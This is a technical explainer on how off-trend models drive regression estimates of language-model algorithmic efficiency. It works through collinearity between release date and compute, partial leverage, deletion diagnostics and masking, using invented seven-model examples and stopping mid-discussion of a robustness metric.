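# Influential models in regressions that separate release date from training compute

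## What these regressions estimate, and why date and compute are hard to separate

Language models get better for two broad reasons. Developers train them with more computation, and developers learn to get more out of each unit of computation through better designs, training procedures and data. To estimate how much each contributes, researchers usually collect many models and record each one's performance, training computation and release date. Then they fit a regression, a formula that attributes part of the differences in performance to computation and part to date.

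Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Researchers use the regression to estimate the efficiency rate, which is how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. At 3× a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of last year's compute. Many papers express this rate as a doubling time, the number of months it takes for better methods to improve performance as much as doubling compute would.

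Forecasters multiply this efficiency rate directly into their projections. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines 1.5× a year from better hardware, 2.5× from larger spending and 3× from better algorithms into roughly tenfold growth a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes 45% of the uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration of AI research to the efficiency rate, though there it mainly means the efficiency of running models, with training estimates as a supplement. The rate also determines how long a rule that singles out models above some compute threshold stays useful. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites rates from 3× to 60× a year, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall a hundredfold in about four years at the lowest rate and in little more than one year at the highest.

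The early work on neural networks did not use a regression. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained a series of image classifiers, mostly from open-source code, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. Because Hernandez and Brown fixed performance and retrained every model, they did not have to separate the effects of date and compute. But the rate depends on the performance level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated halving times of nearly eight months for an easy accuracy level and well under one month for a hard one. They therefore fitted one equation, with terms for year, compute and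 amount of data, to published image classifiers at all accuracy levels, and got a halving time of about nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the method to language models and got about eight months.

### From two coefficients to a doubling time

Studies measure performance in different ways. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Cross-entropy loss is the average, over a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss, so a perplexity of 20 represents about as much uncertainty as an even choice among 20 tokens. Lower is better for both. A benchmark score is the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed test. Because it cannot exceed 100%, researchers often transform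 it before fitting a regression. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the score as a fraction; the log-odds have no upper limit.

Whatever the measure, the simplest version of the regression is:

score = a + b × log10(compute) + g × year

Here b is the compute coefficient, the gain in score from ten times more compute at a fixed date. The time coefficient, g, is the gain in score per year at fixed compute. (With loss in place of score, both come out negative and their ratio is unaffected.)

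The efficiency rate follows in one step. Suppose a developer wants to reach the same score one year later. The year term has risen by g, so the compute term can fall by g, and for that log10(compute) has to fall by g/b. The compute needed therefore drops by g/b powers of ten per year:

efficiency rate = 10^(g/b) per year

A doubling is 0.301 powers of ten, because log10(2) = 0.301. Dividing by the yearly rate and converting to months gives:

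doubling time = 12 × 0.301 × b/g months

If g/b is 0.5, the efficiency rate is 10^0.5, or about 3.2× a year, and the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 / 0.5 = 7.2 months. Some papers use natural logarithms, so 0.693 replaces 0.301. Confusing the two bases changes the doubling time by a factor of 2.3.

Mertens and colleagues fitted the log-odds of scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used three release periods instead of a continuous year and added a term for the developer. Using ten times as much compute added 0.789 to the log-odds, and being released in the last period rather than the first added 0.692. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute for the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about nineteen months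 apart, so compute efficiency grew very roughly 3.5× a year, doubling in a little under seven months.

The time coefficient covers everything other than counted training compute that changed between release dates, so its usual name, "algorithmic progress", somewhat overstates the role of algorithms. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI models, argues that much of the gain probably comes from better data, including text written by other models and distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The compute spent on the larger model usually goes uncounted, which makes the small model look more efficient than it is.

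The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same multiple of compute at every scale, which may well be false. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which the Epoch AI essay discusses, a modern transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) was 6.3 times more efficient than an older recurrent network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. If gains grow with scale like that, a field that keeps scaling up will show steady efficiency gains even in years when nobody invents anything. Mertens and colleagues looked for a related pattern, a compute coefficient that rises from one period to the next. Their estimates were in that direction, but the margins of error were larger than the estimates.

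### When newer models are also bigger

It is hard to separate b from g because developers don't pick the size of their training runs at random, and later models tend to use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites growth of 4.1× a year in the training compute of notable models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of about 5× a year for the most compute-intensive ones. Statisticians call this problem collinearity, which means that two explanatory variables move so closely together that the data provide little evidence about which of them is responsible for the result.

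Suppose every model sat exactly on one line, with compute growing fourfold (0.6 powers of ten) a year, and scores rose by exactly 1.1 points a year. Then any b and g for which 0.6 × b + g = 1.1 would fit the data perfectly, and there are infinitely many such pairs. Each row below shows one.

| Compute coefficient b | Time coefficient g | Efficiency rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 40× a year | 2.3 months |
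| 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.2× a year | 7.2 months |
| 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.4× a year | 27 months |
| 1.83 | 0 | no gain | infinite |

A reader could conclude from the first row that methods are improving very quickly, or from the last that scale explains everything. Adding a thousand more models on the line would make the estimate of the total, 1.1, more precise, but would not show how to divide it between date and compute.

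Real datasets are less extreme but still have this problem. Ho and colleagues list it among the limitations of their 2024 study, writing that "algorithmic improvements and scaling have historically been introduced concurrently", which makes it "hard to disentangle their relative contributions".

The regression can still separate date from compute because real models scatter around the line. Some developers train small models with the newest methods, and a few trained very large ones early. A small recent model that matches a big old one is evidence for a large time coefficient, while a big early model that performs about as well as recent ones of the same size is evidence for a small coefficient. These off-trend models may be a small minority of the dataset, but their unusual position gives them leverage, meaning they can pull the fit towards themselves, so the split between b and g depends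 largely on them.

### A ratio of two uncertain numbers

The headline figure is the ratio g/b, which is more sensitive to errors in the fit than either coefficient is. If a fit underestimates b, it must overestimate g to explain the same total improvement, and both errors raise the ratio. This is why the efficiency rate in the table varies from 40× to nothing while the coefficients change by fairly ordinary amounts.

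The same thing happens with real data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. As a check on their main method, they fitted the basic equation above and got a time coefficient of 0.37 capability units a year and an efficiency rate of 20× a year (95% confidence interval 7× to 40×). Those figures imply a compute coefficient of about 0.28 units per tenfold increase in compute. In another check, they fitted capability to compute alone, then measured how the residuals rose over time among the most efficient models. This gave a compute coefficient of about 0.51, a time coefficient of 0.27 and an efficiency rate of 3.5× a year.

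Ho, Denain and colleagues expected the second compute coefficient to be too high, because a regression on compute alone attributes to size the gains that bigger, newer models get from better methods. Raising the compute coefficient from 0.28 to 0.51 would by itself have cut the rate from 20× to about 5×, and the lower time coefficient accounted for the rest of the drop. Together, the two changes lengthened the doubling time from 2.8 months to 6.6.

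Another weakness of the doubling time is that g is in the denominator, so a symmetric error in g becomes a lopsided error in the doubling time. With b = 1 and g = 0.5 again, the doubling time is 7.2 months. If g could be off by 0.4 in either direction, the doubling time could be as short as 4 months (g = 0.9) or as long as 36 (g = 0.1). As g falls toward zero, the doubling time goes to infinity. If g is negative, the doubling time is too, which would mean that developers need more compute each year for the same performance. The interval that Erdil and Besiroglu report for image classifiers is lopsided in this way, running from 3.55 to 25.4 months around an estimate of 8.95.

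An ordinary dataset can also bring g close to zero. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the 122 models from major developers, the effect of the last period fell from 0.692 to 0.307, with a standard error of 0.230, and the compute coefficient rose from 0.789 to 0.885. The gain over the whole window shrank from 7.5× to about 2.2×, and the margin of error included no gain.

Ho and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in 2024 when they dropped the transformers, roughly half of their data. The central estimate of the doubling time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. This interval more likely reflects a poorly determined time coefficient than infinitely fast progress, which is what a doubling time of zero would mean. The coefficient could be slightly positive or slightly negative, and a slightly negative one produces a long negative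 doubling time. The yearly rate in powers of ten, g/b, avoids this problem because it passes smoothly through zero when g does.

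## Finding the models that carry the time trend

An analyst can find the off-trend models from release dates and training compute alone, before looking at any scores. The full procedure has four steps. Each regression uses ordinary least squares, the standard method, which fits the line with the smallest total squared error.

1. Plot log10 compute against release date. On-trend models form a rising band, with small recent models below it to the right and large early ones above it to the left. A family of models released on one day forms a vertical column.
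2. Regress release date on log10 compute and keep the residuals. A model's date residual is the number of years by which it came out later than its compute would predict (or earlier, if the residual is negative).
3. Regress score on log10 compute and keep those residuals too.
4. Plot the score residuals against the date residuals and fit a line.

The slope of that line equals the time coefficient g from the full regression. JMP's *Statistical Details for Leverage Plots* (2023) lists "added variable plot" and "partial-regression residual leverage plot" among the names for this plot.

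The two slopes agree because of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which Ding proves in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024). By this theorem, the coefficient of any variable in a regression equals the slope on the part of that variable that the other variables cannot predict. For the time coefficient:

g = sum of (date residual × score) / sum of (date residual)²

A model with a date residual of zero adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator of this fraction, so its score has no effect on g. A model with a residual of two years has its score weighted twice as heavily as a model with a residual of one year, and it adds four times as much to the denominator.

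Step 2 is required, but step 3 is optional if the analyst only wants the slope, because the formula contains the raw score. *Linear Model and Extensions* recommends stripping both variables so that the vertical distances from the line match the residuals of the full regression. The standard error needs correcting because software fitting the final line doesn't count the degrees of freedom used in earlier steps. With seven models, it would divide the sum of squared errors by 6 where the full regression divides by 4, which makes the standard error about 18% too small. With 200 models, the difference is negligible.

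Ding's earlier paper, *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020), traces the result to Yule in 1907 and stresses that it is pure linear algebra and assumes nothing about how the data arose. An analyst can therefore use it to find which models produced an estimate even when the regression is badly wrong, but it provides no evidence that the estimate is right.

### Seven models, two of which set the time coefficient

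In the invented dataset below, models A to E follow the trend, with compute growing tenfold a year. S is a small, recent model, released at the same time as E with a hundredth of its compute. L is a large, early model, released at the same time as A with a hundred times its compute.

| Model | Year | log10 compute | Score | Date residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
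| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| S | 4 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| L | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

(Compute is relative to model A, so 2 means a hundred times as much.)

The regression of date on log compute gives a predicted year equal to log10 compute. A to E fall exactly on that line. S came out two years later than the line predicts, and L two years earlier. Putting these residuals into the formula gives:

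g = (2 × 4 − 2 × 2) / (2² + 2²) = 4/8 = 0.5

This is the same as subtracting L's score from S's and dividing by 4, the number of years between them. The two models used the same compute, so the comparison makes sense without any theorem. Four years of better methods raised the score by two points.

Two of the seven models in the fit determine the time coefficient, g = 0.5. The compute coefficient b then follows from the on-trend models. Their scores rise by 1.5 points a year while compute grows tenfold each year, so b + g = 1.5 and b = 1. The doubling time is therefore 7.2 months.

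Removing the effect of compute from the scores makes this easy to see. The score residuals are +1 for S, −1 for L and zero for the other five models, so the plot from step 4 has those five stacked at the origin and S and L at opposite ends of a line with slope 0.5. With raw scores, the slope would be the same, but A to E would spread out in a vertical column at zero on the horizontal axis and look like noise.

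Step 2 regresses date on compute because those residuals show which models determine the time coefficient. Regressing compute on date is closer to how most people would describe an off-trend model ("unusually small for its date"), but those residuals show which models determine the compute coefficient. In this dataset, regressing compute on date gives S and L residuals of −1.11 and +1.11 powers of ten. It also gives A and E residuals of −0.89 and +0.89, even though they are the ends of a perfectly regular trend, because S and L flatten the fitted line.

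Changing one score at a time shows how much the doubling time depends on each model. If the true score of S were 5 instead of 4, g would rise to 0.75, b would fall to 0.75, and the doubling time would halve to 3.6 months. If it were 3, the doubling time would be 18 months. An extra point for E does not change g but raises b to 1.2, which lengthens the doubling time to 8.7 months. An extra point for C, which is in the middle of the trend, changes neither coefficient.

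An on-trend model can still affect the doubling time slightly, through b. To measure each model's share of the influence on the ratio g/b, an analyst can slightly change one score at a time, refit, and record how the ratio changes. Dividing each squared change by the sum of the squared changes gives shares that add up to one. Here S and L have 46% each, and the other five models share the remaining 8%.

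### Leverage and partial leverage

Most statistical software reports a quantity called leverage, which sounds like what is needed here but measures something broader. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, explain it through the table of numbers that turns observed scores into fitted ones. Every fitted value in a linear regression is a weighted sum of all the observed scores:

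fitted scores = H × observed scores, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

X has one row per model and three columns, which hold ones (for the intercept), compute and date. Statisticians call H the hat matrix because it turns the observed scores, y, into the fitted scores, ŷ ("y-hat"). A model's leverage is its diagonal entry in H, which equals the change in its own fitted score if its observed score rose by one point. Because H doesn't contain the scores, leverage depends only on how a model's date and compute compare with those of the other models.

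In a linear regression, each model's leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages add up to p, the number of coefficients. If a model has leverage 1, the regression fits its score exactly, whatever that score is.

Partial leverage isolates the part that concerns one coefficient. For the time coefficient it is:

partial leverage = (date residual)² / sum of all (date residual)²

These values add up to one, so each is a model's share of the information about g. A model's leverage in the full regression equals its leverage in a regression without the date plus its partial leverage for the date, which *Linear Model and Extensions* sets as an exercise.

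| Model | Leverage | Leverage without the date | Partial leverage, time | Partial leverage, compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, E (each) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.18 |
| B, D (each) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| S, L (each) | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Someone who looked only at the leverage column would conclude that four models matter and that A and E matter almost as much as S and L. But A and E get their leverage from being the smallest and the largest models. They help to fix how steeply scores rise along the trend, and contribute nothing to dividing that rise between compute and date. A general leverage table is therefore the wrong tool for this job, and it can mislead in either direction, as a very influential off-trend model of middling size may have unremarkable total leverage in a big dataset. (S and L also hold more than half of the information about the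 compute coefficient, so both halves of the ratio lean on them.)

The contrast gets sharper when the equation has more terms, such as the one Mertens and colleagues include for each developer. A developer with only one model in such a dataset effectively gets its own coefficient, so the fit passes exactly through that model. The model's leverage is then 1, the highest possible value, but its partial leverage for time is zero. For other developers, the date residual now comes from regressing date on compute and the developer terms, so a model counts as off-trend only relative to other models from the same developer. A lab that makes only small models with the latest methods may therefore contribute far less to g than its position on the first plot suggests.

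Hoaglin and Welsch's own example has the same structure, though it concerns wooden beams rather than AI. They predicted the strength of ten beams from density and moisture content. Denser beams tended to be drier, and nine of the ten lay along a sloping band. Beam 4 was fairly light and also dry. Neither value was extreme on its own, but the combination was unusual and gave the beam the highest leverage of the ten, 0.60. Without this beam, Hoaglin and Welsch write, it would be "considerably more difficult to distinguish the two carriers" (explanatory variables). In their data, beam 4 provides 43% of the information about the moisture coefficient, and leaving it out strengthens the correlation between density and moisture from −0.61 to −0.81.

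Many researchers use robust standard errors, which allow some models' scores to be noisier than others'. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that the squared robust standard error of g is a weighted sum of the squared residuals, with weights proportional to partial leverage. In the seven-model dataset, it therefore depends on two residuals. These residuals are too small, because high-leverage models pull the fit towards themselves. If all scores are equally noisy, a model's squared residual is on average only 1 − leverage times the true error variance. At a leverage of 0.64 that is 36%, which makes the basic robust standard error about 40% too small. The HC2 variant divides each squared residual by 1 − leverage, which removes the bias when all scores are equally noisy, but the estimate is still very rough because it is based on two models.

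### What the variance inflation factor leaves out

Researchers who worry about collinearity usually report the correlation between date and log compute, or a number derived from it called the variance inflation factor. With two explanatory variables the factor is:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

where r is their correlation. It gives the variance of the estimated g as a multiple of what it would be if date and compute were unrelated and everything else stayed the same. In the seven-model dataset r is 0.75 and the factor is 2.25, so collinearity makes the standard error of g 1.5 times as large. Most analysts would find that reassuring, since common rules of thumb only raise an alarm at 5 or 10.

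The variance inflation factor measures how severe the collinearity is, but not which models reduce it. Suppose a different dataset has eight models, two at each of four compute levels (1, 2, 3 and 4 powers of ten). At each level, one model came out a year before the trend and the other a year after. The correlation is again 0.75 and the variance inflation factor 2.25, but each model has a partial leverage of one eighth, so a mistake in any one score would have a limited effect on the estimate of g. Both datasets give equally precise estimates of g if the regression's assumptions hold. If the assumptions fail for one model, for instance because a developer misreported its compute or trained it on another model's outputs, the estimate can shift more in the earlier dataset.

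The effective number of models behind the time coefficient can summarize this difference. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared partial leverages, and is 2 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. Readers should worry more about a study with 200 models and an effective number of 6 than about one with 40 models and an effective number of 25, regardless of their variance inflation factors.

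### Cut-offs

Since leverages add up to p, the average over n models is p/n. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest paying particular attention to any point above twice that, 2p/n, and many textbooks and software manuals have adopted the rule. For the seven-model dataset, the cut-off is 6/7, or 0.86. No model reaches it, even though two of them together determine the time coefficient. The rule works poorly in such a small sample because the cut-off is close to the maximum possible leverage of 1.

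In larger samples, the cut-off's main weakness is that it applies to total leverage, so it flags models at the extremes of compute and lone models from small developers along with the off-trend ones. Another weakness is that similar models lower each other's leverage. Lecture notes from Dalhousie University show that if r data points share the same explanatory variables, none can have a leverage above 1/r. Suppose a regression on 30 models has three coefficients, so the cut-off is 0.2, and a lab has released six variants of one base model on the same day with practically the same compute. Each variant can have a leverage of at most about 0.17, so the cut-off would miss all six, although together they might supply most of the evidence about g.

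Partial leverage largely avoids this problem because an analyst can sum it over all variants of a base model, all models in a family or all models from one developer to get that group's share. A ranked list is also more useful than a cut-off, because the analyst can add up the values from the top to see how many models or groups account for half of the overall total. If only three do, the analyst should know a good deal about them before publishing a doubling time.

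High leverage isn't a defect, though. Hoaglin and Welsch point out that extreme points generally provide the most information about certain coefficients, and that discarding them can greatly reduce precision. In the seven-model dataset, discarding S and L would leave five models whose date and log compute are identical, and g would have no unique value. Leverage also doesn't measure whether an off-trend model has moved the estimate. A model could have half of the partial leverage and still leave the estimate unchanged, if its score is exactly what a fit to the other models would predict.

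### Equations with separate terms for parameters and data

Some published estimates come from curves instead of straight lines. The main equation in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues splits compute into two ingredients. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Each ingredient has its own term in the predicted loss, and each term shrinks over time at its own rate:

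loss = P + Q

P = exp(α_const − α_year × t − α_param × ln N)

Q = exp(β_const − β_year × t − β_data × ln D)

Here t is the release date in years from a reference date, and N and D are relative to the smallest values in the dataset. The two constants also vary between the test texts. This equation has no single date column to strip of compute, so the procedure needs an extra step. The analyst fits the curve first, then replaces it with its closest straight-line approximation at the fitted values. The columns of that approximation are the derivatives of the predicted loss with respect to each coefficient:

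| Coefficient | Column entry for each model |
|---|---|
| α_const | P |
| α_year | −t × P |
| α_param | −ln N × P |
| β_const | Q |
| β_year | −t × Q |
| β_data | −ln D × Q |

As before, to find which models determine α_year, the analyst regresses its column on all the others, squares the residuals and divides each square by their sum. Unlike in a linear regression, these shares depend on the scores, because P and Q come from the fitted curve. The shares are also weighted toward models with a large predicted loss, which are mostly small or old. With the published α_param of 0.068, reducing a model's parameter count by a factor of 1,000 makes its P about 1.6 times as large.

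Statisticians call the leverage from these columns tangential leverage. SAS's *Measures of Nonlinearity and Diagnostics* contrasts it with Jacobian leverage, the rate at which a model's fitted value changes when its observed value does. The two agree if the curve fits the data perfectly or can be rewritten as a straight line, but they can be very different if the curve bends sharply. St Laurent and Cook, in *Leverage and superleverage in nonlinear regression*, found that leverage in a curved fit can exceed 1, so that a one-point change in an observation moves the fitted value by more than a point. The chosen equation in the 2024 study had an R² of about 0.91 on held-out data, which leaves fairly small residuals, so the derivative columns are probably a decent guide. Changing each score slightly and refitting is a safer check and takes little computing time for a few hundred models.

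The doubling time in this equation depends on four coefficients. The yearly growth rate of effective compute, in natural logarithms, is α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data. The published values give 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040, or 0.96, which is a doubling time of 8.7 months (the study's headline figure of 8.4 months is a median over resampled datasets). An analyst should therefore use the nudging method to compute shares for the whole expression, not for a single time coefficient.

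Splitting compute into parameters and training tokens gives a model another way to be off-trend. A model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens uses about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, as does one with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. If both came out on the same day, they would have the same position in a regression on date and compute. But the first has 10 tokens per parameter and the second has 1,000, so they are far apart in a regression with separate terms for parameters and tokens. The ratio developers choose has changed over time. Ho and colleagues put GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, at about 1.7 tokens per parameter, close to what the accepted scaling rules of the time recommended, and later rules called for much more data.

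Models with unusual ratios are needed to tell α_year from β_year. If P/Q were the same for every model, the columns for the two coefficients would be proportional, and no amount of data could separate them. Even the hundredfold difference in the last paragraph changes P/Q by only about 28% at the published exponents, so the separation is weak. Ho and colleagues found that neither yearly coefficient was distinguishable from zero on its own, and that one tended to rise when the other fell. This affects the doubling time because the two coefficients have different divisors. Moving 0.01 from β_year to α_year would barely alter the predicted losses, but it would lengthen the doubling time from 8.7 to 9.7 months. It therefore helps to plot both tokens per parameter and compute against release date, since a model can sit exactly on the compute trend and still have a large effect on the result.

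## Removing models one at a time and reading the result

Partial leverage shows which models could move the time coefficient, but whether they do also depends on their scores. The most direct check is leave-one-out deletion. The analyst removes one model, refits the regression on the rest, records the new b, g and doubling time, and puts the model back before removing the next. After doing this for every model, the analyst sorts the models by how much removing each one changed the estimates.

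For a linear regression, there is no need to run the refits. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, gives a formula that recovers every deletion from the full fit. For the time coefficient it becomes:

g with the model − g without it = (date residual / sum of all (date residual)²) × residual / (1 − leverage)

Here "residual" on its own means the observed score minus the fitted score. The formula for b is the same, with compute residuals in place of date residuals. The new b and g give the exact new doubling time. Dividing by 1 − leverage corrects for the removed model's effect on its own fitted score.

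The formula isn't exact for curved equations, such as the one with separate terms for parameters and data. According to the University of Virginia Library's *Detecting Influential Points in Regression with DFBETA(S)*, software output for many models that need iterative fitting is also approximate. An analyst with a curved equation should therefore refit it with each model removed in turn.

### One wrong score among seven models

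The seven-model dataset includes a small recent model, S, and a large early model, L. If someone recorded the score of S as 4.4 instead of 4, the fit to all seven models would give a doubling time of 5.4 months instead of the correct 7.2.

| Model removed | b | g | g/b | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 5.4 |
| S | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.2 |
| L | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 4.1 |
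| E | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 5.6 |
| A | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| D | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 5.5 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 5.4 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 5.4 |
| S and L | – | – | – | no unique answer |

Removing S brings back the correct answer, as it should, because the other six scores are right.

The residuals alone can't be used to identify the wrong score, because S and L both have a residual of 0.14 and only S is wrong. The recorded score of S is 0.4 too high, but S has a leverage of 0.64, so it pulls the fit toward itself and only 36% of the error remains in its residual. This tilts the fit so that it passes below L, whose score is correct. Dividing each residual by 1 − leverage doesn't distinguish the two models either, because each score is 0.4 higher than the other six models would predict. Statisticians call the effect on L swamping, which means that a distorted fit makes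 a sound observation look anomalous. The supplement to *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) illustrates this with simulated data.

L is a sound model, but deleting it gives 4.1 months, the worst estimate in the table. A large change on deletion therefore shows that the estimate depends on the deleted model, but is not evidence that the model is wrong. Here the analyst cannot tell from the dataset which of the two scores to distrust, and has to check how each model was trained and tested.

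Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, describe a simpler version of the same problem, in which one extreme point almost entirely determines the slope. They write that such a regression has "effectively two data points altogether, not n". The extreme point may be a recording error or the crucial evidence everyone hopes to find, and they leave researchers to decide which, using their knowledge of the subject.

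The ranking can depend on the units. S ranks first in months, with a change of 1.8 against 1.3 for L, but L ranks first in powers of ten per year, with 0.21 against 0.17 for S. The yearly rate is better for sorting, because removing a model can put it at the top of the list in months just by pushing g close to zero. Most readers will still want to see the months.

### DFBETA and Cook's distance

Statistical packages print standard versions of these changes. DFBETA is the change in one coefficient when the analyst removes one observation, so in the example DFBETA for g is 0.1 for S and −0.1 for L. DFBETAS, with an S at the end, divides that change by the coefficient's standard error, using an error variance estimated without the observation. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch (1980), in *Regression diagnostics*, are the usual reference for both. (DFBETAS breaks down in the invented dataset, because without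 S or without L the remaining six scores fit perfectly and the error variance is zero. Real data are never that clean.)

SAS lists two cut-offs from the 1980 book for the size of DFBETAS, a general one of 2 and a size-adjusted one of 2/√n. Neither works very well for a doubling time. If g is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, removing one model could make the doubling time nearly five times as long without reaching the general cut-off. The size-adjusted cut-off flags too many models. In a simulation by the University of Virginia Library, about 6.5% of the points exceeded it whatever the sample size, which would be about 13 models in an ordinary dataset of 200. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, argue that 2/√n suits an observation picked at random but is too strict for the most influential one, since the largest of many changes will be fairly large anyway.

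Cook's distance combines the changes in all the coefficients into one number:

D = (1/p) × residual² / (s² × (1 − leverage)) × leverage / (1 − leverage)

where p is the number of coefficients and s² the estimated error variance. It also equals the sum of the squared changes in all the fitted scores, divided by p × s². Cook suggests comparing D with the F distribution to see how far the deletion carries the estimates across their joint confidence region. A move to the edge of the 50% region may be cause for concern, and in an uncomplicated analysis every deletion would stay well within the 10% region. In the example S and L both have a D of 2.4, which corresponds to the 79% region, while A and E have 0.2. So Cook's distance picks out the right pair here.

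Cook's distance, D, can miss a model that matters only for the time coefficient, because it spreads the change over all p coefficients. Cook also gives a version for a single coefficient, which for g is (change in g / standard error of g)², and shows that it can be as large as p × D. A model that shifts g by two standard errors may therefore have a D as low as 4/p. With three coefficients that is 1.33, which is easy to notice. If the equation also has 20 developer terms, p is 23 and D can be as low as 0.17. Cook's strictest benchmark, the edge of the 10% region, is about 0.63 for a dataset of 200 models, so a model with a D of 0.17 would fall well below it and be missed.

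Collinearity can also keep D small when removing a model changes the doubling time a lot. If g rises and b falls so that the trend stays the same, the fitted scores of the on-trend models do not change, and only the few off-trend models contribute to D. Suppose the scores in the example were noisier, with a typical error of half a point, and removing S still changed b and g by the same amounts. D for S would be only 0.14, inside the 10% region, although the doubling time would still go from 5.4 months to 7.2. DFBETAS has the same weakness, because both measures compare the change with the uncertainty of the fit, so a large change in g looks small when g is estimated imprecisely. A list of the doubling times after each removal shows the change directly and needs no cut-off.

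### Deletion and cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses the same refits to help choose between equations, as Ho and colleagues did for their language model study. The analyst uses each refit to predict the omitted model's score, then averages the squared errors. In a linear regression, each error is residual / (1 − leverage), which is the second half of the deletion formula. Cross-validation weights the squared errors equally, whereas deletion multiplies each error by the model's date residual and so includes only the errors that affect g.

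An equation can therefore do very well in cross-validation even when it separates the effects of date and compute imprecisely. In the seven-model example, the held-out predictions account for 98.6% of the variation in scores, but the doubling time ranges from 4.1 to 7.2 months depending on which model is left out.

The contrast is starker with more on-trend models. A dataset could have 98 of them, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 6, plus S and L with their correct scores. An equation with b = 0.5 and g = 1 would predict every on-trend model exactly and miss S and L by a point each. It would leave less than 1% of the variation unexplained, but its doubling time would be 1.8 months, a quarter of the true value.

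### Removing whole groups

Variants of one design, or models from one paper, are likely to share the same flaws, such as a bad compute estimate, uncounted distillation, or test questions in the training data. Removing one variant leaves the others in the regression, where they still support the same result.

If the example contained a second copy of S, with the same date, compute and inflated score, the fit to all eight models would give 5.1 months. Removing one copy would give 5.4 months, hardly more than the 5.3 from removing the on-trend model E. Removing both copies would give 7.2 months. The changes in g from removing each copy separately add up to about a third of the change from removing both together.

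This is masking, where similar observations hide each other's influence. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, study a regression with one variable and no intercept. They prove that as two neighbouring points move away from the rest together, the sum of the effects of removing each one alone tends to zero, whatever the effect of removing both.

One of their simulations is quite similar to the problem of date and compute. They generated 1,000 points with almost no spread in the explanatory variable and added a clump of ten some distance away. The 1,000 points gave very little information about the slope, much as on-trend models give little information about g. The slope was 7.4 with all the data and about −1 without the clump. Methods that add up single deletions picked a mixture of points from the clump and the main body, and removing those points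 did not change the slope's sign.

It therefore makes sense to repeat the deletion exercise with whole papers, whole developers and whole model families. For linear fits, Konrad and Kuschnig extend the one-model formula to any group:

coefficients with the group − coefficients without it = (XₖᵀXₖ)⁻¹ × X_gᵀ r_g

Xₖ has the rows for the models the analyst keeps, X_g has the rows for the group, and r_g contains the group's residuals from the full fit. A dataset of 200 models may have only 30 or 40 developers, so the resulting table is short enough to publish in full.

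If one developer supplied nearly all the off-trend models, deleting that developer's models may leave no usable estimate, as happens without S and L. The analyst should still keep that row in the table, because it shows that the time coefficient depends on a single developer's models. Cook mentions the same limit for single observations, whose distance is undefined if the remaining data cannot determine every coefficient.

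### The smallest set that changes the conclusion

Groups defined in advance will miss combinations that nobody thought of. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) gives a method for finding the smallest share of the data whose removal would overturn a conclusion. One example is a microcredit trial in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4. Removing 15 changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

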